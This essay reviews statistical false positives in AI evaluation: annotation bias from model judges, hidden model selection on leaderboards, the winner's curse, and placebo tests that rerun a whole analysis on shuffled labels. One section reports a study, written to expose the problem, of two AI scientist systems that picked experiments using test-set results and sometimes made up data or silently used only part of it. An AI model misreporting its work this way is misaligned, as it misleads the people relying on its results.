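Random mistakes make a real difference harder to detect but seldom create a false one. A false difference appears when the annotator makes more mistakes of one kind in one group than in the other. Suppose, in an invented example, that two parties' manifestos each supply 1,000 sentences, 30% of them right-wing. A model recognises 90% of the right-wing sentences from each party. It also wrongly marks 5% of one party's left-wing sentences as right-wing and 12% of the other's, perhaps because the second party writes more about taxes. The model then reports 30.5% right-wing sentences for the first party and 35.4% for the second, with a p-value of about 0.02, even though it agrees with the human annotators on 91% of all sentences. A model judge that prefers one system's style of answer can produce a false difference between two systems in the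 same way.

More data make this worse, because the random variation shrinks and the bias does not. With 10,000 sentences per party, the same error rates would give a p-value of practically zero. In a search among specifications, by contrast, the false-positive rate stays roughly constant as the sample grows. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes the same point about AI evaluations. Rephrasing the prompt, switching the judge or changing the temperature (a setting for the randomness of a model's output) can reverse a ranking. Standard confidence intervals don't include this variation, so they miss the true value more often as the data grow.

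Good agreement with human annotators thus gives little protection against this risk. On one task, Baumann and colleagues found model-and-prompt combinations that had an F1 score of 93% (a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and misses) but still had a combined risk of 50%. They also found no correlation between the risk and how well the human annotators agreed with each other.

A regression predicting wrong conclusions from the features of each analysis explained 15% of the variation. Whether the analysis had found a significant difference accounted for the largest share of that 15%, followed by the task. When the human annotations gave a p-value just above 0.05, the false-positive rate approached 70%. Prompt style (whether the prompt included examples and how detailed it was) accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. That understates the effect of prompts, because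 the best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than ten points of F1 on average, and the regression attributes the effect of those differences to F1 instead of prompt style.

Human annotations reduce false positives. A researcher who discards the model's annotations and uses 100 human ones has a false-positive rate of about 10%. Adding human annotations to the model's without correcting for the model's bias leaves the rate at 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference, which uses the human annotations to estimate and remove that bias, lowers the rate to about 5% with as few as 100 of them. But such corrections can raise the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with combining the two sources without correction.

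### What counts as a null

All these false-positive rates depend on a substitute for the truth. Baumann and colleagues call a hypothesis null when the human annotations show no significant difference, but a sample that is too small can also hide a real difference. If the human annotations give p = 0.06 and the model's give p = 0.04, they count a false positive, even if the two estimates are nearly identical.

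Baumann and colleagues tested how often this happens by checking, for each hypothesis, whether the model-based estimate differed significantly from the human-based one. Among the false positives, it did so in only 43% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. In the rest, the data are consistent with both sets of annotations having the same underlying effect, although a non-significant difference does not show that they do. Part of the 26% to 33% may therefore reflect the 5% significance cut-off rather than a bias in the annotations.

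A second check instead raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate, from 19.7% to 31.3%. Baumann and colleagues estimated the probability that each difference exists in the wider population, then redrew the list of true nulls 1,000 times according to those probabilities. Many human-based results with p-values just below 0.05 were probably false positives themselves, and the original rate counted a model as correct when it reproduced them.

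Including the random splits in the average, by contrast, lowers the overall false-positive rate. When a random draw assigns texts to groups, annotation errors can't be systematically related to the group, so the false-positive rate should be close to 5% for any annotator. The rate for groups based on keywords or on facts about the author is probably higher than the average.

The paper also gives more than one value for some quantities. GPT-4o's false-positive rate is 26.3% in the main results, but the second check starts from 19.7%. The combined risk is about 27% for the largest models and 47% for the smallest in a list of recommendations, but 31% and 50% in the main results. The mismatched values may be left over from an earlier version. Both sets of values put the false-positive rate far above 5%.

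### Searching for a result on purpose

A researcher who tries every combination of model and prompt can get false positives much more often than one who picks a single combination. For each null hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues checked whether at least one combination gave a significant difference.

| Result the researcher wants | All 18 models | Seven best models |
|---|---|---|
| Any significant difference where there is none | 94.4% | 69.7% |
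| A positive difference where there is none | 71.2% | 38.3% |
| A negative difference where there is none | 82.5% | 42.5% |
| No significant difference where there is one | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| A significant difference in the wrong direction | 68.1% | 19.9% |

Baumann and colleagues conclude that almost anything can be made to look significant. Their figures support this for a researcher who may use weak models and accepts an effect in either direction. A researcher who must use a capable model and wants an effect in a particular direction can get a significant result for roughly 40% of null hypotheses. That is eight times the nominal 5%, or sixteen times the 2.5% that a two-sided test allows in one direction.

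Seven models with five prompts each give 35 specifications. If each had a false-positive rate of 26% and their errors were independent, practically every null hypothesis would produce at least one false positive. The observed 69.7% is lower because the models tend to make the same mistakes on the same texts. For the same reason, agreement from a second model is weaker evidence than agreement from an independent annotator. When Baumann and colleagues required two of the best models to produce the same false result with the same prompt, the share fell only to 61.1%.

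Like the 60.7% in the 2011 simulations, these rates apply to a researcher who will use every option. Uncertainty about which null hypotheses are true affects these rates less than the earlier ones, because a conclusion that changes with the prompt is unreliable whether or not the null is true.

### Publishing the best of many models

Evaluators can also search among models. A company that privately tests several versions of a model and submits the best one to a public leaderboard has in effect tried several specifications, even if the leaderboard scores every submission correctly. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release and published the best. Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried or how similar they were, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants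 a published lead could withstand rather than trying to correct the lead.

Their calculation starts from the null case that makes false positives most likely, in which all *k* variants are exactly as good as a public competitor. Each variant's lead over the competitor, divided by its standard error, is then a draw from a standard normal distribution. The leads are correlated, because the variants resemble one another and because the same competitor's score is subtracted from each. If every pair of leads has correlation *r*, the probability that the largest exceeds a cut-off *c* is

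E[1 − Φ((*c* − √*r*·*G*)/√(1 − *r*))^*k*]

*G* is a standard normal variable representing what the variants' leads have in common, and Φ is the normal distribution function. The leads are independent once *G* is fixed, so the *k*th power is the probability that none of them exceeds *c*, and subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one does. The expectation E averages this over *G*. With *r* = 0 and a one-sided 5% cut-off (*c* = 1.645), the formula reduces to 1 − 0.95^*k*.

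For 27 variants, it gives the following false-positive rates for someone who tests the published lead as if the company had tried only one model:

| Correlation between leads | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.46 | 41% |
| 0.56 | 35% |
| 0.92 | 13% |
| 1 | 5% |

The inflation therefore depends heavily on a correlation that outsiders cannot observe. Yang and Chen measured it in a family of models that they fine-tuned from Qwen2.5 and scored on two benchmarks, GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems) and MMLU (14,042 exam questions on many subjects). The variants' results had a correlation of 0.90 when all questions were pooled, but only 0.46 when the two benchmark scores were averaged, as a leaderboard might do. Averaging gives the benchmarks equal weight, and scores on the smaller one, GSM8K, have much more random variation. GSM8K supplied 91% of the variance of the average,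 and the correlation on GSM8K alone was only 0.40.

That value assumes that another version of the benchmark would contain new questions on the same subjects. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects, the correlation rose to 0.92. If each variant's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the competitor's, the correlation between leads equals the correlation between variants. The false-positive rate would then be 41% if only the questions change and 13% if the subjects change too.

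Yang and Chen then examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 395 models by their average score on six benchmarks. They tested each model's lead over the one ranked just below it, for a total of 394 leads. Even assuming that nobody had tried hidden variants, only three leads were statistically significant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

Some of the other 391 leads may reflect real differences between models, so they cannot all be counted as false positives. Neighbours among 395 ranked models will have similar scores, but a model at rank 10 may still be clearly better than one at rank 200. Still, a claim that one model beats the next almost always lacks statistical support. Hidden selection can only overturn a lead that looks significant, so it matters for few claims on this leaderboard. One of the three significant leads loses its support if the company tried as few as three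 variants. The top-ranked model's lead stays significant only if its hidden variants were highly correlated. Yang and Chen could not check whether any company on the leaderboard had selected its submission, and their guarantee does not cover variants that a company develops in response to its benchmark results.

### The winner's curse

The highest score in a comparison tends to be too high, even when every company submits only one model. A benchmark score is partly luck, and the top model is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose two models would each solve 79% of an unlimited supply of tasks. On a sample of 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the higher of the two scores will be about 1.0 point too high on average.

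In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top score on each of 14 benchmarks overstates the winning model's true performance. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked all models on that sample, and compared the winner's score there with its score on the full set. They then averaged the excess and rescaled it to the size of the full benchmark. Because each sample uses every model's results on the same tasks, the method accounts for models that tend to succeed and fail together. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks.

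When Xu and colleagues took their snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, 173 models had scores and two were tied for first at 79.2%. They estimate that the top score was overstated by 0.9 points, which lowers both models to 78.3%. In the repeated samples, the two leaders ranked first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-ranked model ranked first 26.4% of the time. They place 13 models in a leading group whose order cannot be determined from the benchmark.

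The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the 13 gains were smaller than the estimated overstatement of 0.9 points. Those seven may still reflect real improvements, because each earlier record was also a top score and therefore overstated, and the two overstatements partly cancel when the records are compared. Even so, a gain of four tasks is too small to establish that the newer model is better.

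Xu and colleagues checked their correction by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The winner's score on the first half differed from its score on the second by an average of 2.38 points across benchmarks before correction and 0.73 points after. They show that when several models are about equally good, the overstatement shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tasks. Halving the 0.9-point overstatement on SWE-bench Verified would therefore take about 2,000 tasks, and reducing it to 0.1 points about 40,000. Keeping the tasks private would not reduce the overstatement, because it comes from chance in which tasks are sampled rather than from developers having seen them.

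### AI systems that choose which experiments to report

AI scientist systems, which use language models to propose an idea, run experiments and write a paper, can make the same selection without a person involved. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a classification task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. A hidden rule determines whether a sequence of coloured shapes is acceptable.

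Neither system trained its models on the test data, but both choose which experiments to report with an internal scoring step that has access to test-set results. Luo and colleagues found that this step systematically favoured experiments with strong test performance, even when their training or validation results were weak. A test set can give an unbiased estimate only if it isn't used to choose among candidates, so the reported performance is inflated, like the top score on a leaderboard. For example, if a system tried ten methods on 1,000 test examples, each with a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors, and reported the best result, it would overstate the accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points on average. This figure illustrates the mechanism; Luo and colleagues did not measure it.

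The systems did not favor benchmarks on which their own methods did well, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that they picked metrics to improve their results. However, both systems sometimes made up their own data or used only part of the supplied data without mentioning it in the paper. Such choices are hard to detect afterwards. An automated audit that read only the finished paper identified problems with 51% accuracy, about as good as guessing between two options. When the audit also had the system's logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%.

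This evidence covers two systems and one kind of task. It concerns inflated performance, which is a separate measurement from how often AI analysts report a difference in data that contain none.

### Published claims that a new method is better

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely published claims are to be wrong. It reviewed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference, of which 126 were about classifying images and 221 about segmentation (outlining a structure such as a tumour). More than 80% of the papers claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test.

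For classification, the median gain in accuracy was 0.01, and the median test set, among papers that had a separate one, contained 500 images. On a test set of that size, a gain of 0.01 means five more images classified correctly. Whether that difference could be due to chance depends on how often the two methods disagree. The papers seldom reported this, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from other data sets.

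As an invented example, suppose two methods disagree on 49 of 500 images, and the new method is right on 27 of them and the old one on 22. If both methods were equally likely to be better beforehand, there is about a 24% chance that the new one is actually no better. With eight times as many images and the same proportions, that chance falls to about 2%. This agrees with Christodoulou and colleagues' finding that a gain of this size, 0.01 in accuracy, needs a test set at least eight times the median size.

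They calculated this probability for papers that used the most common metrics, which were accuracy for classification and the Dice coefficient (a measure of the overlap between two outlined regions) for segmentation. It exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers.

The 86% includes every classification paper with more than a 5% probability of a false claim, so a paper at 6% is included even though its claim is probably right. The published figures also set rough limits on the share of claims that are false. Under a prior that favours neither method, the probability of a false claim cannot exceed 50% when the new method has the higher score. That probability is therefore between 30% and 50% for 58% of classification papers, between 5% and 30% for another 28%, and below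 5% for the remaining 14%. The expected share of false claims in classification is then between 19% and 38%. The same arithmetic for segmentation gives 9% to 23%.

These limits assume that the comparison in each paper was fair. Christodoulou and colleagues note that researchers often test several models on the same test set and report the best, but the calculation by Christodoulou and colleagues does not account for that selection. However, if new methods usually are improvements, a prior that favours neither method makes the claims look less reliable than they are.

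### Why the figures cannot be pooled

The studies count different things, and they divide by different totals.

| Measurement | What is counted | Out of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation, false positives | Significant differences with a model's annotations | Hypotheses with no significant difference in human annotations | 26% to 33% |
| Annotation, combined risk | False, missed and reversed differences | An equal mix of null and real differences | 31% to 50% |
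| Annotation, deliberate search | Hypotheses for which some model and prompt give a false positive | Hypotheses with no significant difference in human annotations | 94.4%, or 69.7% with the best models |
| Leaderboard leads | Leads too small to be significant | Adjacent pairs on one leaderboard | 391 of 394 |
| Winner's curse | Percentage points by which the top score is too high | No total, since this is an average error | 0.09 to 3.86 points |
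| Medical imaging | Papers with a probability above 5% that the claim is false | Papers with the required metrics | 86% and 53% |

Only the first row approximates the false-positive rate of an ordinary analysis, and even that row treats human annotations as the truth. The rates of 19% and 77% that Zeng and colleagues measured for cross-validation are more reliable, because they come from comparisons constructed to have no difference. But those rates are for an invalid test, while the annotation study used a valid test on faulty data, so an average of the two would not describe any actual evaluation.

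The three most common summaries of the same error rates can differ widely. Suppose GPT-4o's rates from the annotation study apply to 1,000 hypotheses, of which 600 are null and 400 concern real differences. The analyst gets 158 false positives, misses 127 real differences and gets the direction of 17 others wrong. The false-positive rate is 26%, the share of wrong conclusions is 30%, and the share of significant results that come from null hypotheses is 37%. If 900 of the hypotheses are null, the false-positive rate stays at 26% and the share of wrong conclusions falls to 27%, but the share of significant results that come from null hypotheses rises to 78%.

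Converting an overstatement in points into an error rate requires knowing the size of the lead. An overstatement of 0.9 points can change the ranking when a model leads by 0.2 points, but not when it leads by 10.

None of these studies measured a false-positive rate for safety or dangerous-capability evaluations, which test, for instance, whether a model helps people carry out a cyberattack. Messing only mentions that evaluations of language models influence which safety standards get adopted. The annotation study is relevant where a model judge decides whether an answer is harmful, and the winner's curse is relevant where someone reports the best of several attempts to make a model safe. The percentages from these studies do not carry over to safety evaluations, because they depend on the tasks, the judge and how many real differences there are. Missing a real increase in a dangerous capability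 may also be more dangerous than a false positive, because it could let an unsafe model pass. In the annotation study, even the best models missed real differences more often than they produced false ones.

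## The case for rerunning the whole analysis on reassigned labels

False positives were hard to measure in the annotation and leaderboard studies because nobody knew which differences were real or how strongly the specifications were correlated. Randomly reassigning the labels solves both problems. Every difference the analysis finds on reassigned labels is false, so the analyst only has to count them. The analyst also doesn't need to estimate the correlation, because the specifications all run on the same reassigned data and any overlap between them affects the count just as it affected the original search.

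### Placebo laws

The best-known precedent comes from economics. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) examined a standard method for estimating the effect of a state law, which compares the change in an outcome in states that passed the law with the change in states that did not. They took about two decades of survey data on American women's wages, chose a year and half of the states at random, and ran the usual regression as if those states had passed a law that year. They repeated this with new random draws. Because the laws were fictitious, a sound test would have found an effect for about 5% of them, but the regression found one for up to 45%.

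The false-positive rate was too high because a state's wages in one year resemble its wages in the next, while the usual standard errors treat the years as independent. Economists knew about this problem in principle, and the placebo laws showed how large it was in the kind of data they used. Bertrand and colleagues also used placebo laws to test which alternative methods brought the rate back towards 5%, and they added an artificial 2% effect to the wages to see how often each method would detect a real one.

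Each of these tests repeated a single regression. Trying several regressions before reporting one adds a second source of false positives, so the placebo test must repeat the whole search.

### The algorithm

A placebo test of a whole analysis has five steps:

1. Write the analysis down as a rule that turns labelled data into a report. The rule states which specifications the analyst tries and when a result counts as a difference.
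2. Reassign the labels in the same way as the design assigned them.
3. Apply the whole rule to the reassigned data, repeating every choice of sample, preprocessing and estimator.
4. Record whether the rule would report a difference, and save the test statistic of the best result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 *B* times, and divide the number of reported differences by *B*.

The result estimates the false-positive rate of the whole procedure. If the true rate is *p*, the estimate has a Monte Carlo standard error, meaning the error that comes from using a limited number of random reassignments, of

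√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*B*)

With *p* = 0.05 and *B* = 200, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a sound procedure could easily show a placebo rate of 3% or 7%. Two thousand reassignments reduce the standard error to 0.5 points. Detecting severe inflation takes far fewer runs. If the true rate were 60.7%, as in the 2011 simulations, 200 reassignments would estimate it with a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is more than precise enough to reject the procedure.

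How the analyst reassigns labels in step 2 depends on the study's design. In METR's developer trial, a placebo run would flip a new coin for each task that was originally assigned by coin flip. When two models answer the same questions, the analyst can randomly swap their answers within each question, assuming that equally good models give interchangeable answers. When one person supplies many records, all of that person's records have to receive the same new label.

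Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated what happens when an analyst ignores this last point. The study concerns machine-learning models that predict a person's health from weeks of phone or wrist-sensor data. Here the label is the class that the model has to predict, such as patient or healthy control. Each simulated participant supplied between 8 and 30 records, none of which contained any information about the label. A test that treated the records as independent still found a link between the data and the labels in 70% to 80% of the simulated studies, whether they had 20 participants or 80. When Alve reassigned labels by participant and reran the analysis, the rate was between 2.5% and 10%. Each rate comes from only 40 to 60 simulated studies, so the rates are imprecise, but the gap between the two methods is far too large to be due to chance.

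In step 3, the analyst has to find every part of the analysis that uses the labels, including parts that are easy to overlook. For example, a placebo run of the developer trial would have to recompute the averages that Becker and colleagues used to fill in missing review times, because the original averages depend on the real labels.

Alve reported making a mistake of this kind. Cross-validation is often stratified so that each fold has about the same mix of classes, which makes the folds depend on the labels. In an early version of one analysis, Alve kept the folds built from the real labels while shuffling everything else. The model's average placebo score was an AUROC of 0.471. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5, and a placebo average below that makes the real result look more impressive than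 it is. When Alve rebuilt the folds for every reassignment, the average rose to 0.490 or 0.499 (the paper gives both values).

All specifications must also use the same reassignment. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) studies where information about proteins first appears in a neural network. It counts an onset when five neighbouring layers in a row exceed a threshold, and it measures how often this happens on shuffled labels. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so shuffling separately for each layer would make five successes in a row look much rarer than they are. If a rule required only one success, separate shuffles would instead overstate the false-positive rate, because they would make the specifications look independent.

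Repeating a search can take a lot of computing. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, count 1,010 model fits for a common form of nested cross-validation, in which an inner round chooses among 20 candidate settings and an outer round tests the choice. Repeating this for 200 reassignments would take 202,000 fits, or 11 hours for a data set of 1,000 observations and 12 days for one of 10,000 at their illustrative speeds. Alve ran a single specification on 201 reassignments of one data set, but repeated the search on only 23.

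Evaluations of finished language models usually take less computation to rerun. Shuffling the labels does not change the models' answers, so the analyst can reuse those answers and any annotations made without knowledge of the labels. Each placebo run repeats only the steps from sample selection to the final test. For a search over 35 specifications, 1,000 reassignments require 35,000 regressions, which a laptop can often finish in minutes.

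### A p-value that accounts for the search

The same runs can also correct the reported p-value. Let *T* be the test statistic of the best result in the real analysis, and let *T*₁ to *T*_B be the best results from the *B* placebo runs. The corrected p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of runs with *T*_b ≥ *T*) / (1 + *B*)

As in any permutation test, if the label has no effect on any unit, the real assignment is just one more random draw, so the chance that its result ranks among the top 5% is at most 5%. This holds whatever the rule does to get from the data to the statistic, even if it tries thousands of specifications, as long as it treats every data set identically. The 1 in the numerator counts the real assignment, which is always at least as extreme as itself, so the p-value can never be zero.

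In the earlier example, the evaluator split a test set into halves, and only the whole set looked significant (*z* = 2.05, uncorrected *p* = 0.04). In a placebo run, the evaluator shuffles the labels, computes the statistics for the whole set and both halves, and saves the largest in absolute value. That maximum reaches 2.05 in about 9.4% of runs, so the corrected p-value is about 0.094.

The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, would give 0.12. It is stricter because it allows for the worst possible relationship among the three tests, whereas the placebo runs reproduce the actual one. Based on the placebo runs, the best of the three results would need a *z* of about 2.32, instead of 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level.

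The number of reassignments limits how small the p-value can get. With *B* = 19, the minimum is 1/20, or 0.05. On a public data set of wrist-sensor recordings from 55 people, some with depression, Alve's model had an AUROC of 0.928. None of 201 placebo runs reached that score, so the p-value is 1/202, or 0.005. On phone data from 38 students, seven of whom had symptoms of depression, the AUROC was 0.636, above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Nine of 57 placebo runs did at least as well, so the p-value is 10/58, or 0.17. These runs repeated one specification chosen in advance, so they do not correct for a search over specifications.

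### Fixed-pipeline and full-search placebos

A fixed-pipeline placebo reruns only the specification that the analyst reported, while a full-search placebo repeats the analyst's whole search on every reassignment of the labels. The two are the same if the analyst tried only one specification. Otherwise, a fixed-pipeline placebo compares the best of several real results with single placebo results, and the best of several tends to look stronger than a single result even when there is no real effect.

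Alve measured the difference in simulated studies with 40 participants and no effect. The analyst had one, four or eight candidate models to choose from. The table shows how often each kind of placebo led to a p-value of 0.05 or less, and the AUROC that the top 5% of placebo runs exceeded.

| Candidates | False positives, fixed-pipeline | False positives, full-search | 95th percentile, fixed-pipeline | 95th percentile, full-search |
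|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| 4 | 10.0% | 3.3% | 0.667 | 0.715 |
| 8 | 24.0% | 4.0% | 0.667 | 0.719 |

With eight candidates, an AUROC of 0.69 would look significant against the fixed-pipeline distribution but not against the full-search distribution. The fixed-pipeline threshold barely changes as the number of candidates grows, because it doesn't account for them.

The rates are very uncertain. Each row comes from 25 to 30 simulated studies, and 24% against 4% means six false positives against one in 25. The 95% intervals are about 9% to 45% for the first rate and near zero to 20% for the second. Both placebos used the same simulated studies, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but even if all the disagreements went the same way, a test of five against none gives a p-value of 0.06. The evidence for the direction of the effect comes mainly from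 the argument about the winner's advantage, which needs no simulation. Alve's figures agree with that argument, but they shouldn't be used to estimate how much a fixed-pipeline placebo understates the rate in other studies.

Alve's real data also show that the choice of placebo may not matter. Repeating the search on the wrist-sensor data raised the 95th percentile of the placebo scores from 0.676 to 0.715, but the observed score of 0.928 was far above both, and the p-value was 1/24 either way. The average placebo score also rose, from about 0.50 to 0.56. This is odd because the search chose its model on data kept apart from the final test, which should keep it from raising the average score on noise. Alve suspects that part of the shift may come from pooling the scores of different kinds of model, and calls for at least 999 reassignments to settle the question.

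*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) gives a more general reason to repeat the selection. The strength of a convincing result as evidence for a claim depends on the probability of getting such a result when the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting one when it is false. The first probability is often close to 1 and hard to raise, so the strength of the evidence depends mostly on keeping the second low. Running the analysis on data with no effect measures the second probability, but only if the run repeats the whole procedure, including the rules for selecting results and splitting the data.

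Kamitani and Shirakawa use a hypothetical example to show how much a shallow control can miss. Suppose a single analysis gives a convincing result 90% of the time when the claim is true and 2% of the time when it is false. The ratio of these rates is 45, so a convincing result is strong evidence. If the researcher ran 20 independent analyses and reported the best, the chance of a convincing result when the claim is false rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, and the ratio falls to at most 3. A control that reruns only the winning analysis would still show 2%. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the gap between perceived and actual evidence "phantom evidence". They are concerned with generative AI, which makes it easy both to produce convincing results and to try many analyses. They argue for deep controls but do not measure how often shallow ones mislead.

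### Selecting features on noise

In one case, a fixed-pipeline placebo understates the problem and even appears to confirm a false result. Baygin and colleagues describe a data set with 60 observations, 30 in each of two classes, and 10,000 features that are pure noise. The analyst first uses all 60 labels to pick the features that best separate the classes, then cross-validates a classifier on those features. The classifier's accuracy is 93.3%. When the analyst instead repeats the feature selection using only the training set in each fold, accuracy drops to 51.7%, about what guessing would achieve.

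Baygin and colleagues built this example for teaching and chose the numbers of right and wrong answers by hand, so neither percentage is a measurement. But the mechanism is real and easy to check. About 500 of 10,000 noise features will correlate with the labels at the 5% significance level by chance, and the strongest will have a correlation of around 0.5. These chance correlations also hold in the test observations, because the analyst used those observations to find them.

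Now suppose the analyst shuffles the labels after selecting the features and reruns only the cross-validation. The selected features have no relationship to the new labels, so accuracy falls to about 50%, and the original 93.3% looks highly significant. If the analyst instead selects features again after each shuffle, the new features match the new labels by chance, and accuracy is similarly high in each placebo run. The comparison then shows that 93.3% is typical of this procedure on noise.

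### Placebo runs in evaluations of AI models

Published evaluations differ in how much of the analysis they repeat. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether large pretrained models of brain recordings can distinguish groups of patients. It uses a fixed-pipeline placebo, shuffling the labels 100 times and refitting the same classifier each time. In separating Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, one pretrained model has an AUROC of 0.687 (p = 0.02) and another has 0.670 (p = 0.10). The two analyses also differ in whether they classify short stretches of recording or averages for each person. Each p-value is correct for its own pipeline, but an evaluator who could report either result would need a third p-value, from shuffled-label runs that repeat the choice between them.

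The same gap appears in a randomised experiment on language models. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) tests whether the format of a written theory affects the program that a model builds from it. After dropping the most extreme of its 16 blocks of data from each analysis, the study reports a p-value of 0.0025 for a linear analysis and 0.057 for a rank-based one. Both values are exact because they are computed from all 32,768 possible assignments, but exactness does not help a reader judge a result that depends on which analysis the researcher prefers.

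Other studies repeat part of the search. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) trains a simple classifier to predict from a language model's internal states how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. It shuffles the correct categories 1,000 times. Most of its tests keep the classifier's main setting fixed, but one chooses it again on every shuffle. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity* (2026) repeats all tuning on each of 200 shuffles but keeps the folds fixed, which is harmless only if the labels weren't used to make them.

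These studies repeat the tuning of a model, which software already automates. Alve's search also covers different features and types of model. None of them repeats the choice of which samples to keep, though METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much that choice can matter. Analysts usually choose samples by hand, in response to what they see, and a person cannot forget the first analysis and search afresh 200 times. An AI analyst can, though its choices raise a separate problem.

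A placebo test can also show that a procedure controls false positives. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, compared 15 open language models on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of 2,365 science questions, and 11 of them on three other benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, they compared all 105 pairs of models under two prompt settings, with no solved examples and with two, which made 210 comparisons. Testing each at the 5% level would almost certainly have produced false positives. They therefore required a difference of about 3.5 standard errors on ARC-Easy. This cut-off was meant to hold the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false claim on a benchmark, at 5%.

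To check this, Li and Ni shuffled the models' names within each question 200 times per benchmark, which preserves each question's difficulty. Depending on the benchmark, at least one pair of models appeared to differ in 5.0% to 7.0% of shuffles, with a Monte Carlo error of 1.5 to 1.8 points. Across all four benchmarks, 49 of 800 shuffles (6.1%) produced a false claim. This is slightly above the target but within two standard errors, and a separate simulation with 2,000 invented benchmarks gave 4.3%. The procedure therefore works roughly as intended. Li and Ni fixed it in advance, so the check had no search to repeat.

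Another of Li and Ni's checks shows that a placebo rate reflects only the kind of chance variation that the shuffling imitates. They compared each model's answers under half of the prompt wordings and answer orders with the same model's answers under the other half, so any declared winner was a false positive. A simpler method that averages the two prompt settings had passed a simulated test with a false-positive rate of 4.3%, but it declared a winner in 18.7% of these self-comparisons. Their own procedure did so in 3.6%. A change of wording can make all questions easier for a model at once, and swapping names among models that received the same prompts does not reveal this effect. An evaluator who compares models tested with different prompts would need a placebo test that also varies the prompts.

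### What the test leaves open under random assignment

Even with properly randomised labels, the corrected p-value tests only the sharp null hypothesis that the label had no effect on any unit. If a treatment changes how much outcomes vary, this can mislead an analyst who wants to compare averages.

Suppose *n*₁ tasks with AI have times with variance σ₁², and *n*₂ tasks without it have variance σ₂². In a large sample, the difference between the two averages has a variance of

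σ₁²/*n*₁ + σ₂²/*n*₂

Shuffling mixes the two groups, so each shuffled group contains some of the more variable tasks. The difference between the shuffled averages then has a variance of about

σ₁²/*n*₂ + σ₂²/*n*₁

The group sizes are swapped between the two expressions. The expressions agree if the groups are equally large or equally variable, but otherwise the permutation test misjudges how much the difference in averages varies by chance. For example, suppose there are 50 tasks with AI, with a standard deviation of two hours, and 200 without, with a standard deviation of one hour. If the averages are truly equal, a test at the 5% level reports a difference about 18% of the time. If the standard deviations are swapped, so that the larger group is the more variable one, it does so only 0.4% of the time.

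The placebo rate does not reveal this problem. Reassigned labels create two groups with the same spread, so a test that assumes equal variances has a 5% false-positive rate on those labels but not on the real comparison. The usual remedy is a test statistic that divides the difference in averages by a standard error that allows each group its own variance. In large samples, this keeps the false-positive rate near 5% even when the treatment changes the spread. Groups of similar size also reduce the problem. In METR's trial, where the two groups of tasks were similar in size and spread, the formulas give a false-positive rate of about 4.8%, ignoring any grouping by developer.

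The correction also covers only the choices in the written rule. Alve points out that it cannot account for choices the analyst made while developing the rule, after seeing earlier results. When nobody assigned the labels at random, as with public and private test items, the shuffled labels may not resemble any assignment that could have happened.

### Planted effects

A procedure can have a low placebo rate and still be unable to find anything. A rule that always returns "no difference" has a false-positive rate of zero. *When Features Beat Noise* (2025), which proposes a method for choosing useful features, reports that the method selects none on shuffled labels in any of its data sets. A method that never selects anything would get the same result, so the paper also shows that the method selects some features when the labels are real, though nobody knows how many of those features are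 useful.

To measure the procedure's power to detect an effect of a given size, the analyst repeatedly reassigns the labels, adds an effect of that size to one group, and reruns the whole search. In a trial of developers, the analyst could add the effect by multiplying the times in the placebo AI group by 1.2. The power is the share of runs in which the procedure reports the effect, using the corrected cut-off.

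In Alve's simulations, the participant-level permutation test kept its false-positive rate near 5% but missed most effects in small studies. It detected the larger of two planted effects in 25% of studies with 20 participants, 52% with 40 and 93% with 80. It detected the smaller effect, which was half the size, in only 17.5% of studies even with 80 participants. A null result from this test in a 20-person study is therefore very little evidence that there is no effect.

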